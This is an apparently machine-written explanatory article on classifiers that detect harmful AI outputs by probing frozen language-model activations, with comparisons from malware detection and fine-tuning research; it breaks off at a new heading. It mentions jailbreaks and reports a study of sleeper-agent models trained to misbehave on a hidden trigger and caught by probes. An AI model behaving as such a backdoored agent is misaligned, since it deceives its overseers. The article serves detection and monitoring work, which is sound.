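# Learned representations as features for classifiers that detect harmful AI outputs

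## What is a harm classifier built on learned features?

A harm classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, for instance because it would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, train the models to refuse harmful requests. But users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse, so the companies use classifiers as a second line of defence. When a classifier's score passes a set limit, the company can block the answer or send the conversation to a stricter check.

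Engineers build such classifiers in two main ways. They can train an entire neural network on examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless. Or they can take a network already trained for another purpose, usually predicting text, leave it unchanged, and train only a small classifier on the numbers the network computes internally.

### The two designs

A neural network for text is a stack of layers that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token from the previous layer's vectors. These vectors are the network's activations. The vector that represents a whole text is its learned representation, and each number in it is a feature. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes.

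In an end-to-end classifier, training on the harm labels adjusts every weight in the network. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a standard method to build comparison models of this kind in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They took existing language models, replaced the final layer, which turns activations into predicted words, with a classification layer, and trained the whole network on labelled examples. Such a classifier still benefits from what the network learned earlier. A classifier built on learned features can start from the same pretrained network, but training on the harm labels leaves that network unchanged.

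With a frozen network they may not. McKenzie and colleagues also ran texts through Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model from Meta, recorded the activations at layer 31 and trained a small classifier on those. Such a classifier is a probe. The simplest kind is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

- x is the learned representation of the text, a list of d features. In the smaller Llama model that Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, used, d is 4,096.
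- w is a list of d weights, one per feature. The product w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, so a feature with a large positive weight pushes the score towards "harmful" when its value is high.
- b, the bias, is one number that shifts the score of every text by the same amount.
- sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a sum of −4.6 about 0.01.
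- p is the resulting estimate of the probability that the text is harmful.

Training finds the w and b that bring p close to 1 on harmful examples and close to 0 on harmless ones. The usual penalty for an example with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) is the cross-entropy, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which grows quickly as p gets close to the wrong label. The developer then picks a threshold and flags every text whose p exceeds it. Geometrically, w and b define a flat boundary through a d-dimensional space, so the method works only to the extent that harmful and harmless texts already lie on different sides of some such boundary, a property called linear separability.

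These small classifiers vary widely in size. Logistic regression on 4,096 features has 4,097 parameters. The probe of Khatri and colleagues has six layers and 12.6 million parameters, still only 0.16% of the language model's total. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried an approach between the two designs. They retrained a copy of the language model's last layer as a classifier and shared all the earlier layers with the original.

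### Why a text predictor would encode harm

This approach works only if the frozen network's activations are already organized in a way that relates to harm, even though the network wasn't trained to detect it. The way language models learn gives reason to expect this. During pretraining, the network is given text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts all the weights to reduce this penalty over billions of tokens. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so this process, called self-supervised learning, needs no human labels.

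*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) explains why learning to predict text should help with classification. Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A good text predictor gives ":)" a higher probability than ":(" after a positive review, so the sign of the difference between the two probabilities sorts the reviews. That difference is a linear classifier on the model's predictions, with weight +1 on one token, −1 on the other and 0 on the rest. Adding "This movie is" to the end of each review and comparing words such as "good" and "boring" works better. The paper also proves that if a task can be solved this way, a language model whose prediction loss is within ε of the best possible yields features on which a linear classifier has an error of order √ε.

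The argument depends on this assumption, which was checked on sentiment and news topics but holds less obviously for harm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that prompts asking for help with a cyberattack closely resemble everyday requests from people who defend computer systems. A prompt of each kind may well continue in similar words.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) shows both the promise and a limit of building classifiers on learned features. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, with no sentiment labels, then froze it and fitted logistic regression to its 4,096 features. This classifier reached 91.8% accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences, against 90.2% for the best earlier system,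 an ensemble of 30 models. One feature tracked sentiment so closely that a threshold on it alone classified a second set of film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 features. But on Yelp reviews of businesses, with 598,000 labelled training examples, the frozen features reached 95.2%, slightly below the 95.6% of a plain linear classifier on word sequences. Radford and colleagues suspected that a network trained on product reviews captured little about hospitality or location, and that a linear classifier on fixed features can improve only so far.

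The most direct evidence about harm itself concerns prompts. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) fed malicious and normal questions to models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and trained simple classifiers on the last token's activations at each layer. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer and above 95% a few layers later. It was about as high in base models, which have had only pretraining, as in models that also had safety training, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to distinguish the two kinds of question during pretraining.

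The 95% may be misleading, though. The malicious questions came from three published test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so a classifier could score well by detecting who wrote the question. Zhou and colleagues take the near-chance result before the first layer as a sign that their classifiers do not overfit. But that result cannot rule out this problem, because at that stage the last token's vector contains no information about the rest of the question, including its style.

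Two studies that varied the pretraining data give stronger evidence that the data matter. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a share of posts, from none to 25%, from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then probed for toxicity in 8,960 short texts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements written by the language model GPT-3 and labelled by people. Probes on the model with the most 4chan text were more accurate by roughly one percentage point on average, with a bigger gain among the best-performing parts of the network. The researchers' explanation is that a network must represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so a concept that is rare in the training data shares its direction with unrelated ones. Filtering all the toxic text out of the training data may therefore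 make toxicity harder to detect later.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found a related effect in 1.7-billion-parameter models. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger, added examples of refusals, and varied when in pretraining they introduced this material. The earlier they introduced it, the better a linear probe on the last layer separated safe from unsafe web text. The gain was slight with these changes alone, but much clearer when they also inserted a special marker into harmful passages, which is in effect a harm label. A developer who pretrains this way has moved some of the labelling into pretraining, so the learned features now depend partly on harm labels.

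### Prompt, output or exchange

A classifier can judge the user's prompt, the model's output, or both together (the exchange). Results for one do not carry over to another. A harmful prompt may be met with a refusal, which is a harmless output. An output such as "heat the mixture slowly and keep the lid off" could come from a recipe or from instructions for something dangerous, depending on the question before it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives this kind of weakness as the reason for moving to exchange classifiers from an earlier system that examined outputs in isolation.

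Much of the research on probes covers only prompts. Cunningham and colleagues studied only prompts, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens a deployed model processes. Kramár and colleagues did the same and left outputs for future work. Khatri and colleagues describe their probe as a detector of harmful prompts, but they note that one of their two test sets, BeaverTails, is about harmful responses. They report nearly equal scores on BeaverTails and the other set, AEGIS 2.0, which is about prompts.

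What counts as a positive case varies too. McKenzie and colleagues look for "high-stakes" interactions, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. A patient's question about a drug dose would qualify, even though it is harmless.

### From diagnostic tool to monitor

Probes were first used to study networks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors held. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to image recognition and named the linear probe. It compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which measure it without changing it. In ResNet-50, an image network, a probe on the raw input got 99% of test images wrong, while a probe on the last block of layers got 31%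 wrong. The error fell from almost every block to the next.

In one experiment, a probe on a small network for handwritten digits cut its error from 8% to 2% by using layers that had not been trained. A good probe score alone therefore does not show that training put the information there, so later researchers began comparing their results against untrained networks.

Belinkov points out that a probe can show that a property is decodable from a network's activations, but not whether the network uses that property. A probe therefore isn't enough to show that a model "already knows" a prompt is harmful, as people often say.

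*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) distinguishes diagnostic probes, which measure how easily information can be decoded, from ordinary classifiers, which have to perform well on real-world data. Researchers keep diagnostic probes simple because a large probe might learn the task by itself and spoil the measurement. That isn't a problem for a monitor, which only needs to catch harmful text. The concern is instead that the pattern it learned may not stay associated with harm over time and on other people's prompts.

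The move to monitoring was well under way by 2024, when Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A sleeper agent here is a model that researchers trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Linear probes predicted with an AUROC (defined below) above 99% when such models were about to misbehave, although the probes' training examples contained nothing about the trigger or the bad behaviour. Google has since started using probes in Gemini, and a linear probe is the first stage of the production-grade system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

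### Counting the errors

Four measures are common in this field. Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

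Take a service with 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Although the classifier seems excellent, only 90 of its 1,090 alarms are correct, a precision of about 8%. Perfect recall would raise precision to only 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

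This often doesn't show up in test results. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%. McKenzie and colleagues use balanced test sets like this, whereas Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible share of real traffic. Recall and the false positive rate are safer to compare because they do not depend on the proportion of harmful examples.

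AUROC does not depend on the mix of harmful and harmless cases either, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag a third or half of harmless users. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On their test data, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report a modified AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lower rates.

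### Three claims for the design

Developers give three reasons for putting a small classifier on a frozen network, and each is a claim to test.

A harm classifier built on learned features should need few labels, because the features have already been learned. Radford and colleagues matched earlier sentiment systems with as few as a dozen labelled examples. Their Yelp result suggests that this advantage does not hold when labels are plentiful.

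The classifier should also need little extra compute. A deployed language model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication per feature, or a few thousand per token. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that this takes six orders of magnitude less compute than running a separate language model. The saving applies only when the frozen network is the model being monitored. A developer who runs a second network to get features needs all the compute that network requires.

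A classifier built on learned features should also be easier for a person to inspect. Logistic regression gives each feature one visible weight, but the weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the feature represents. Most features lack a meaning as plain as that of Radford's sentiment feature. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a small number of more readable features, are one attempt to solve this problem.

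## What do malware detection and other security tasks show about extracted features?

Antivirus engineers had to choose between extracted features and end-to-end classifiers before chatbot companies did. They need to detect malware (software written to do harm), often without running the program. They can train a neural network to find useful patterns in the program's raw bytes, or they can compute features that experts consider informative and train a classifier on those. In the best-known comparison, the classifier trained on expert-chosen features performed slightly better. But people designed those features by hand, so the result is only indirect evidence about features that a network has learned.

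### The EMBER comparison

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released data on 1.1 million Windows programs. The training set has 300,000 malicious, 300,000 harmless and 300,000 unlabelled files. The test set has 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files from the following two months. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products. A file counted as malicious if more than 40 products flagged it, and as harmless if none did. Files flagged by 1 to 40 products got neither label, which is why Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively "easy".

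They computed eight groups of features. Five of them require software that understands the Windows program format:

- general information, such as the file's size and whether it has a digital signature
- header fields, such as the type of machine the program is for
- imported functions, which the program borrows from Windows or other libraries
- exported functions, which the program offers to others
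- the name, size and entropy of each section, the blocks into which the format divides a file

The other three treat the file as a plain run of bytes:

- how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs
- how often each value occurs in orderly and in random-looking stretches of the file
- statistics on readable text, such as the number of web addresses

Entropy measures how random a stretch of bytes looks. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the fraction of bytes that have each value. It equals 0 if all the bytes are the same and 8 if all 256 values are equally common, as they nearly are in encrypted data.

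Programs import different numbers of functions, but a classifier needs a list of fixed length. Anderson and Roth therefore used a hash function to assign each function name to one of 1,024 slots in a fixed but arbitrary way. The complete vector for each file has 2,351 numbers.

They trained a classifier on these vectors with LightGBM, a program that builds boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature, such as whether the file imports more than 50 functions. The results lead to a leaf that holds a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The final score is sigmoid(f₁(x) + … + f₁₀₀(x)), where x is the feature vector and fᵢ(x) is the number from tree i.

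The opponent was MalConv, an end-to-end classifier that reads raw bytes. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020), who include its main designer, describe how it works in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*:

1. The network looks up a vector of eight numbers for each byte. Training sets these vectors.
2. Two sets of 128 filters pass over the file in windows of 512 bytes. One set looks for patterns, and the other scales its results up or down.
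3. The network keeps only the highest value that each filter reaches anywhere in the file, which leaves 128 numbers.
4. A small classifier turns those numbers into a probability.

MalConv therefore also classifies from a short list of features, but the malware labels trained every step that produces them.

| | Boosted trees on features | MalConv on raw bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a false positive rate under 0.1% | 92.99% | 92.2% |
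| Recall at a false positive rate under 1% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| AUROC | 0.9991 | 0.9982 |
| Parameters | under 10,000 | about 1 million |
| Training | 3 hours, after 20 hours of preparing the vectors | 10 days on two graphics processors |

At the looser threshold, the trees missed about 1,800 of the 100,000 malicious files and MalConv missed about 2,700. That difference matters to an antivirus company, but it is small compared with the difference in computing the two models required. Anderson and Roth did not tune the trees, so the features could probably have done better. They also lacked the memory to train MalConv on batches as large as its designers used. They report one result per model, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary with retraining.

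Anderson and Roth also tested an older tool, the Adobe Malware Classifier, which uses seven hand-picked features. It flagged 53% of the harmless files and missed 8% of the malicious ones. Most of its harmless training examples were reportedly parts of Windows, so it may have learned to separate Windows components from everything else. They could not tell whether this or the age of the training data caused the errors, but in either case the hand-picked features did not make up for unsuitable training data.

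### Why the features won

The comparison changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate a cause. There are three plausible ones.

The first is that experts already knew the file format. A Windows program has a header that points to a table of imported functions, which is a fair summary of what the program can do. The EMBER features include this table directly. MalConv had to learn from labels alone that some bytes near the start of a file are addresses of bytes much further on.

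Files are also very long, with some Windows programs exceeding 100 MB. Training the original MalConv on just the first 2 MB of each file took 128 GB of graphics memory. For the EMBER comparison, Anderson and Roth gave it only the first 1 MB, whereas the hand-made features summarised whole files. MalConv's design also made it hard to connect distant parts of a file. Raff and colleagues give the example of a program that contains encryption code, which is much more suspicious if the program also opens the user's files, as ransomware does. These two pieces of evidence may be far apart, but MalConv's filters cover only 512 bytes at a time.

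Finally, bytes with close numerical values need not have similar meanings. In a photograph, a brightness of 116 is almost the same as 117, so an image network can use the distances between pixel values directly. In a program, byte 116 can make an Intel processor jump elsewhere if two values were equal, while 117 makes it jump if they were not. In a piece of text, the same 116 is the letter "t". This is why MalConv needs its first step, which *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) describes as placing bytes in a space where distances are defined.

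### What later work found

Raff and colleagues removed the length limit in 2020. MalConv keeps only the position with the highest activation for each filter, so they first searched the file for those positions without storing anything else, then trained on only those pieces of the file. Memory use fell by a factor of 116, and training became up to 25.8 times faster. They used part of the savings to add a mechanism that lets one part of a file influence how the network processes another, and they report that this improved accuracy.

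Their survey of earlier work also suggests that byte networks came closer to the performance of hand-made features than EMBER's reputation implies. The antivirus company Avast trained a similar network on files of up to 512 KB and found that it performed close to the expert features from its commercial product. Combining the two kinds of feature raised accuracy by 4%, so the network's features contained useful information that the expert features lacked. The security company FireEye examined another such network and found that it had learned patterns much like those an analyst would look for.

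A later test favoured the expert features more clearly. Ponte and colleagues took versions of the trees and MalConv that other researchers had trained on EMBER, each with a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on its original test data, and ran them on two other collections. On malware from before 2018, the trees caught 91% with a 0.4% false positive rate, and MalConv caught 78% with a 2% false positive rate. On files from 2022, the trees caught 75% of the malware and MalConv caught 74%, but MalConv flagged 4.8% of the harmless files and the trees only 0.3%.

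However, feature extraction can fail. The software could not process 5.4% of the files in the older collection, most of them harmless. MalConv, which has no extraction step, processed all of them. Counting each failure as malware would have raised the trees' false positive rate on that collection from 0.4% to 12%, so Ponte and colleagues advise treating such files as harmless.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of the dataset, covers 3.2 million files in six formats and adds 88 features that record errors and warnings from the parsing software, because malicious files often do not parse cleanly. Boosted trees caught 94.48% of the malware from the 12 weeks after the training period, at a 1% false positive rate. The researchers trained only trees, so their results do not show how a byte network would do on the same files.

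One of their results also weakens the first explanation for EMBER's outcome, since it suggests that accurate detection doesn't always require knowledge of a file's structure. For PDF documents and Linux programs, they used only the features that need no knowledge of the format, such as byte counts and text statistics, and the AUROC still exceeded 0.99 for both.

The features worked less well on two harder tests. For the first, Joyce and colleagues mixed 303,000 harmless files with 6,315 malicious ones that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first. The trees' area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, was 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.57 on this one. It was 0.90 on the second test, which used 2,709 malicious files from families absent from the training data. Part of the drop comes from the smaller share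 of malicious files, which was 1% to 2% in these tests and half in the ordinary test set. But the AUROC, which does not depend on that share, also fell on the first test, from 0.997 to 0.954.

*Evaluating Ensemble and Deep Learning Models for Static Malware Detection* (2025) still describes feature-based methods as consistently better than MalConv, citing the original EMBER benchmark. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that boosted trees trained on expert features beat MalConv, one early neural network that reads raw bytes. The margin was small on EMBER's own test files and larger on two other collections.

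### Trees, networks and tables

EMBER's result may be due as much to its tree model as to its features. The extracted features form a table, with a row for each file and a column for each feature, and tree models for a long time did better than neural networks on this kind of data.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree methods with four neural networks on 45 tables from many fields. They used at most 10,000 training examples for the main results and tried about 400 settings of each model per table. The tree methods performed better however much tuning the researchers allowed.

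They then altered the tables to find out why. They first smoothed the training labels, so that similar rows got similar labels. This markedly reduced the trees' performance but barely affected the networks, which suggests that the original tables contained abrupt patterns that the networks had never learned. Removing the least informative columns narrowed the gap between simple networks and trees somewhat, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

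The third experiment matters most for learned representations. The researchers multiplied every row x by a random rotation matrix R, so that each new column became a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation destroys no information, and a linear classifier can undo it exactly because w·x = (Rw)·(Rx). A simple neural network starts by computing such products, so the rotation doesn't affect it either. But a tree splits on one column at a time, and after the rotation no single column is meaningful on its own. The networks beat the trees on the rotated data, reversing the original ranking.

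Trees do well when each column has its own meaning, like age or file size. *Efficient Malware Detection with Optimized Learning on High-Dimensional Features* (2025) shows a similar effect. LightGBM reached 97.52% accuracy on 384 features picked from a longer list. It reached 94.85%, with about twice as many errors, on 384 mixtures of the features, which principal component analysis chose to preserve as much of the variation in the data as possible. The comparison isn't quite even, because the method that picked the features used the labels and principal component analysis does not.

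These findings are about the models of 2022. *A Survey on Deep Tabular Learning* (2024) says neural networks made for tables overcome many limits of trees, but the networks it lists at that point date from 2016 to 2020, before Grinsztajn and colleagues ran their tests. The survey therefore gives little reason to revise their result, and neither work shows whether trees still lead today.

### Replacing expert features with learned ones

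Ajayi, Barakat and McGarry (2025) came closer to the question of learned features in *Leveraging VAE-Derived Latent Spaces for Enhanced Malware Detection with Machine Learning Classifiers*. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then tries to rebuild it, on a later version of EMBER's features with 2,381 numbers per file. It has two halves:

- The encoder turns an input x into 32 means μ and 32 standard deviations σ, and draws the compressed version z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise.
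- The decoder tries to reconstruct x from z.

The penalty is the squared reconstruction error plus a term that keeps the distribution of z close to a standard bell curve. This stage is self-supervised. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained five ordinary classifiers on the 32 means. Their accuracy on EMBER was as follows:

| Classifier | 32 learned features | All 2,381 features, untuned | All 2,381 features, tuned |
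|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 93.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| LightGBM | 87.2% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Single decision tree | 90.3% | 93.9% | 91.8% |
| Logistic regression | 73.4% | 55.6% | 88.7% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 72.9% | 53.5% | 53.5% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that learned features can improve accuracy, but their results support this only for the two weakest classifiers. All three tree methods did worse on the learned features, and LightGBM scored eight percentage points below even its untuned version. Logistic regression gained 18 points over its untuned version, but that version was probably badly set up, since tuning alone raised its accuracy to 88.7% on the full feature list. The gain was more convincing on a second malware dataset, BODMAS, where logistic regression reached 81.6% on the learned features, compared with 74.8% on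 the full list even after tuning. The tree methods lost accuracy on BODMAS too.

The table also shows that results depend heavily on the classifier. When both were tuned and used the same 2,381 features, LightGBM beat logistic regression by more than nine points. In the original EMBER comparison, expert features and raw bytes were less than one point apart in recall.

The autoencoder's design and training data help explain why it did not help more. It had to compress 2,381 numbers into 32, and it was trained to minimize reconstruction error, which favours preserving whatever varies most, whether or not that relates to malware. The encoder can therefore drop a rare sign of malware in one column with almost no increase in error. Ajayi and colleagues also discarded EMBER's unlabelled files, which the autoencoder could have learned from but an ordinary classifier could not. This left the autoencoder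 with only labelled files to learn from, and its inputs were features that experts had already extracted.

Learned features may do better on inputs that don't fit easily into a table. Ajayi and colleagues describe an earlier study that used a different kind of autoencoder to compress graphs of the system functions that each Android app calls. The autoencoder's features raised the accuracy of both a linear classifier and LightGBM by roughly 4%.

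### When a summary discards the evidence

Hand-made features did harm in one study of network traffic. In *Malicious Network Traffic Detection via Deep Learning*, Galinkin (2020) tried to detect malware on Android phones from the timing of pings, short messages that check whether a device responds. The data covered 218 apps, 120 of them malicious, with five recordings per app, each consisting of the time gaps between 100 pings.

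Earlier researchers had summarised each recording in seven features: three kinds of average, the standard deviation, the variance, the maximum and the minimum. Accuracy fell from 80.3% on the raw gaps to 76.9% on the summary for a random forest, from 63.4% to 55.1% for a simple neural network, and from 65.8% to 55.3% for a support vector classifier. Since 55% of the apps were malicious, always answering "malicious" would have been about as accurate as the last two classifiers were on the summary. None of the seven features depends on the order of the gaps, so the summary discarded any evidence in that order.

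Information theory puts a limit on what extraction can do. Let X be the input, Y the label and I(X; Y) their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For any way f of computing features from the input,

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Extracted features never contain more evidence about harm than the original input, and they contain the same amount if the transformation f is reversible. They can only put that evidence in a form that is easier for a particular classifier to use. Galinkin also tried the Fourier transform, a reversible transformation that rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves, and the random forest still reached 79.6%.

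This is weak evidence about network security in general, because it covers 218 apps and accuracy was modest throughout. It is still a useful contrast to EMBER, whose features preserved thousands of details that experts had reason to care about, while the seven statistics only summarized the timing.

### Which conditions hold for language model output

Length is mostly not a problem for classifiers of AI outputs, which have no close equivalent to MalConv's 1 MB limit. A language model has to process the whole exchange to write its answer, so a classifier doesn't need a summary merely because the text is too long to read.

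Language models also face the problem of arbitrary symbols, because they store tokens as numbers from a list, and token 5,000 is no closer in meaning to token 5,001 than to any other. MalConv had to learn what bytes mean from 600,000 labelled files, whereas a pretrained language model has learned what tokens mean from billions of tokens before anyone labels an example. This is a strong reason to expect learned features to help, but it applies equally to an end-to-end classifier that starts from the same pretrained network. MalConv was trained from scratch, so its defeat doesn't show whether a developer should freeze a pretrained network or train all of it.

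Expert knowledge of the input is harder to replace. Windows programs follow a published format, but engineers have no specification for where to look for harm in a text. A classifier on a language model's activations relies instead on pretraining to have found the relevant properties. The autoencoder results show that training without labels can discard such properties, but they are not a close precedent, because predicting the next word across a huge range of text is a very different task from compressing a table of expert features.

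The choice of classifier probably changes as well. Most features in a language model have no clear meaning on their own, so its activations look more like the rotated tables of Grinsztajn and colleagues than like EMBER. This suggests that linear classifiers should trail tree-based classifiers by less than they do on malware. That needs testing on each representation, however, because a random forest beat logistic regression by 20 points in the autoencoder study, even though the features were learned.

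A malware label also applies to a single file, while the harm in an AI output may depend on the prompt. If a classifier's features come from the output alone, the limit above applies, with X as the full exchange of prompt and output. Training on the output cannot recover evidence that was only in the prompt.

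## When does a frozen pretrained network beat training the whole network?

The malware comparisons did not settle whether a developer should freeze a pretrained network or fine-tune it by training all its weights further on the labelled examples. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. A frozen network can do better when the new data differ from the training data, but most of the evidence for this comes from images.

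### Accuracy on familiar and shifted images

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trained image classifiers on one kind of image and tested them on another. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. The study covers ten of them:

- DomainNet: training on sketches, testing on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects
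- Living-17 and Entity-30 (two shifts): training on some members of each category, such as black bears and sloth bears, and testing on others, such as brown bears and polar bears
- FMoW: training on satellite images of North America, testing on Africa and Europe
- CIFAR-10 (two shifts): training on small photographs of animals and vehicles, testing on a separate collection called STL and on CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of the original
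- ImageNet (four shifts): training on photographs in 1,000 categories, testing on a close imitation (ImageNetV2), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) and photographs that tend to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A)

The frozen design fitted logistic regression to the features from the network's second-to-last layer. Fine-tuning put a new last layer with random weights on the network and trained everything. The settings for both methods were chosen on familiar data only. A combined method trained the last layer first and then the whole network.

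| Method | Average accuracy on familiar data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the frozen network | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The frozen network beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to reproduce the original data as closely as possible. The frozen network led by 18 to 24 points on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and by 2.5 to 6 points on the other five shifts it won. DomainNet is unusual because fine-tuning did worse there even on sketches like those it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, with around 20,000 images, may have been too small.

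### How fine-tuning damages good features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a simplified network that has two layers and no nonlinear steps. Its prediction for an input x is

ŷ = v · (Bx)

where the matrix B turns the input into features, and v, the head, is the last layer that turns the features into a prediction. Pretraining has already produced a good B, but v is new. If y is the correct answer and the penalty is (ŷ − y)², the gradient with respect to B is

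2(ŷ − y) v xᵀ

Training subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from B at each step. The damage then happens as follows:

1. The new head is random, so its predictions are wrong and ŷ − y is far from zero.
2. The error changes B as well as v, even though B was already good.
3. The change affects some inputs more than others. For another input u, the features move by an amount proportional to x · u, which measures how much u overlaps with the training example x. If u is perpendicular to every training example, its features do not move at all.
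4. The head adapts to the altered features of the training data. It is then wrong for inputs whose features stayed as they were.

Suppose a network has two inputs and one feature, and the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂. The pretrained feature is exactly that sum, so the correct head weight is 1. In every training example, x₂ is 0. The table shows the results of fine-tuning with very small steps from three starting points.

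| Starting head weight | Final head weight | Final feature | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + 1.82x₂ |
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + 0.79x₂ |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |

All three fit the training data perfectly, but only the last is correct when x₂ is not 0. Training a linear classifier on the frozen feature would also have given the weight 1, because no other weight fits.

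Fine-tuning damages the features because the head starts far from the right one, and the features change while the network trains to make up the difference. This can happen without the large gradients that a random head produces. The example shows the same damage with a head that starts at zero and with tiny steps, and Kumar and colleagues' proof covers both starting points. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers picked the best stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data itself, fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the frozen network.

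The proof requires nearly perfect pretrained features and shifted data that vary in directions the training data never covered. Real networks meet these conditions only loosely. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but the shifted images' features moved almost as much instead of staying fixed.

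Freezing loses its advantage if the features are not good enough. When Kumar and colleagues used features from the pretraining method MoCo-v1 instead of its successor, MoCo-v2, fine-tuning could do better than freezing even on shifted data. Imperfect features may also prevent a linear classifier from fitting the familiar data, while fine-tuning can change the features until the classifier fits.

### Training the last layer first

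The third row of the example suggests that if the head already fits when fine-tuning begins, the error is small and the features change little. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the last layer on the frozen network first, then fine-tuned the whole network. On Living-17, this moved the features about one-twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. The two-step method had the best average accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, and it took about as much computing as fine-tuning because training a last layer takes little computing.

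Training the head before the rest of the network doesn't always beat leaving the network frozen. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) reports three comparisons on shifted images in which a plain linear classifier did as well or better on average: 45.0% against 44.9%, 54.4% against 53.3%, and 67.4% against 64.5%. On familiar images, though, training the head first was 1.5 to 4.2 points more accurate. Researchers have since tried other ways to keep a network close to its pretrained state. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) lists averaging the old and new weights, fine-tuning with the original pretraining task, and penalising the distance from the old weights.

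With all these methods, a harm classifier can no longer save computation by reusing the deployed model's activations, unless the developer retrains only the final layer, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

### Text gives a less clear answer

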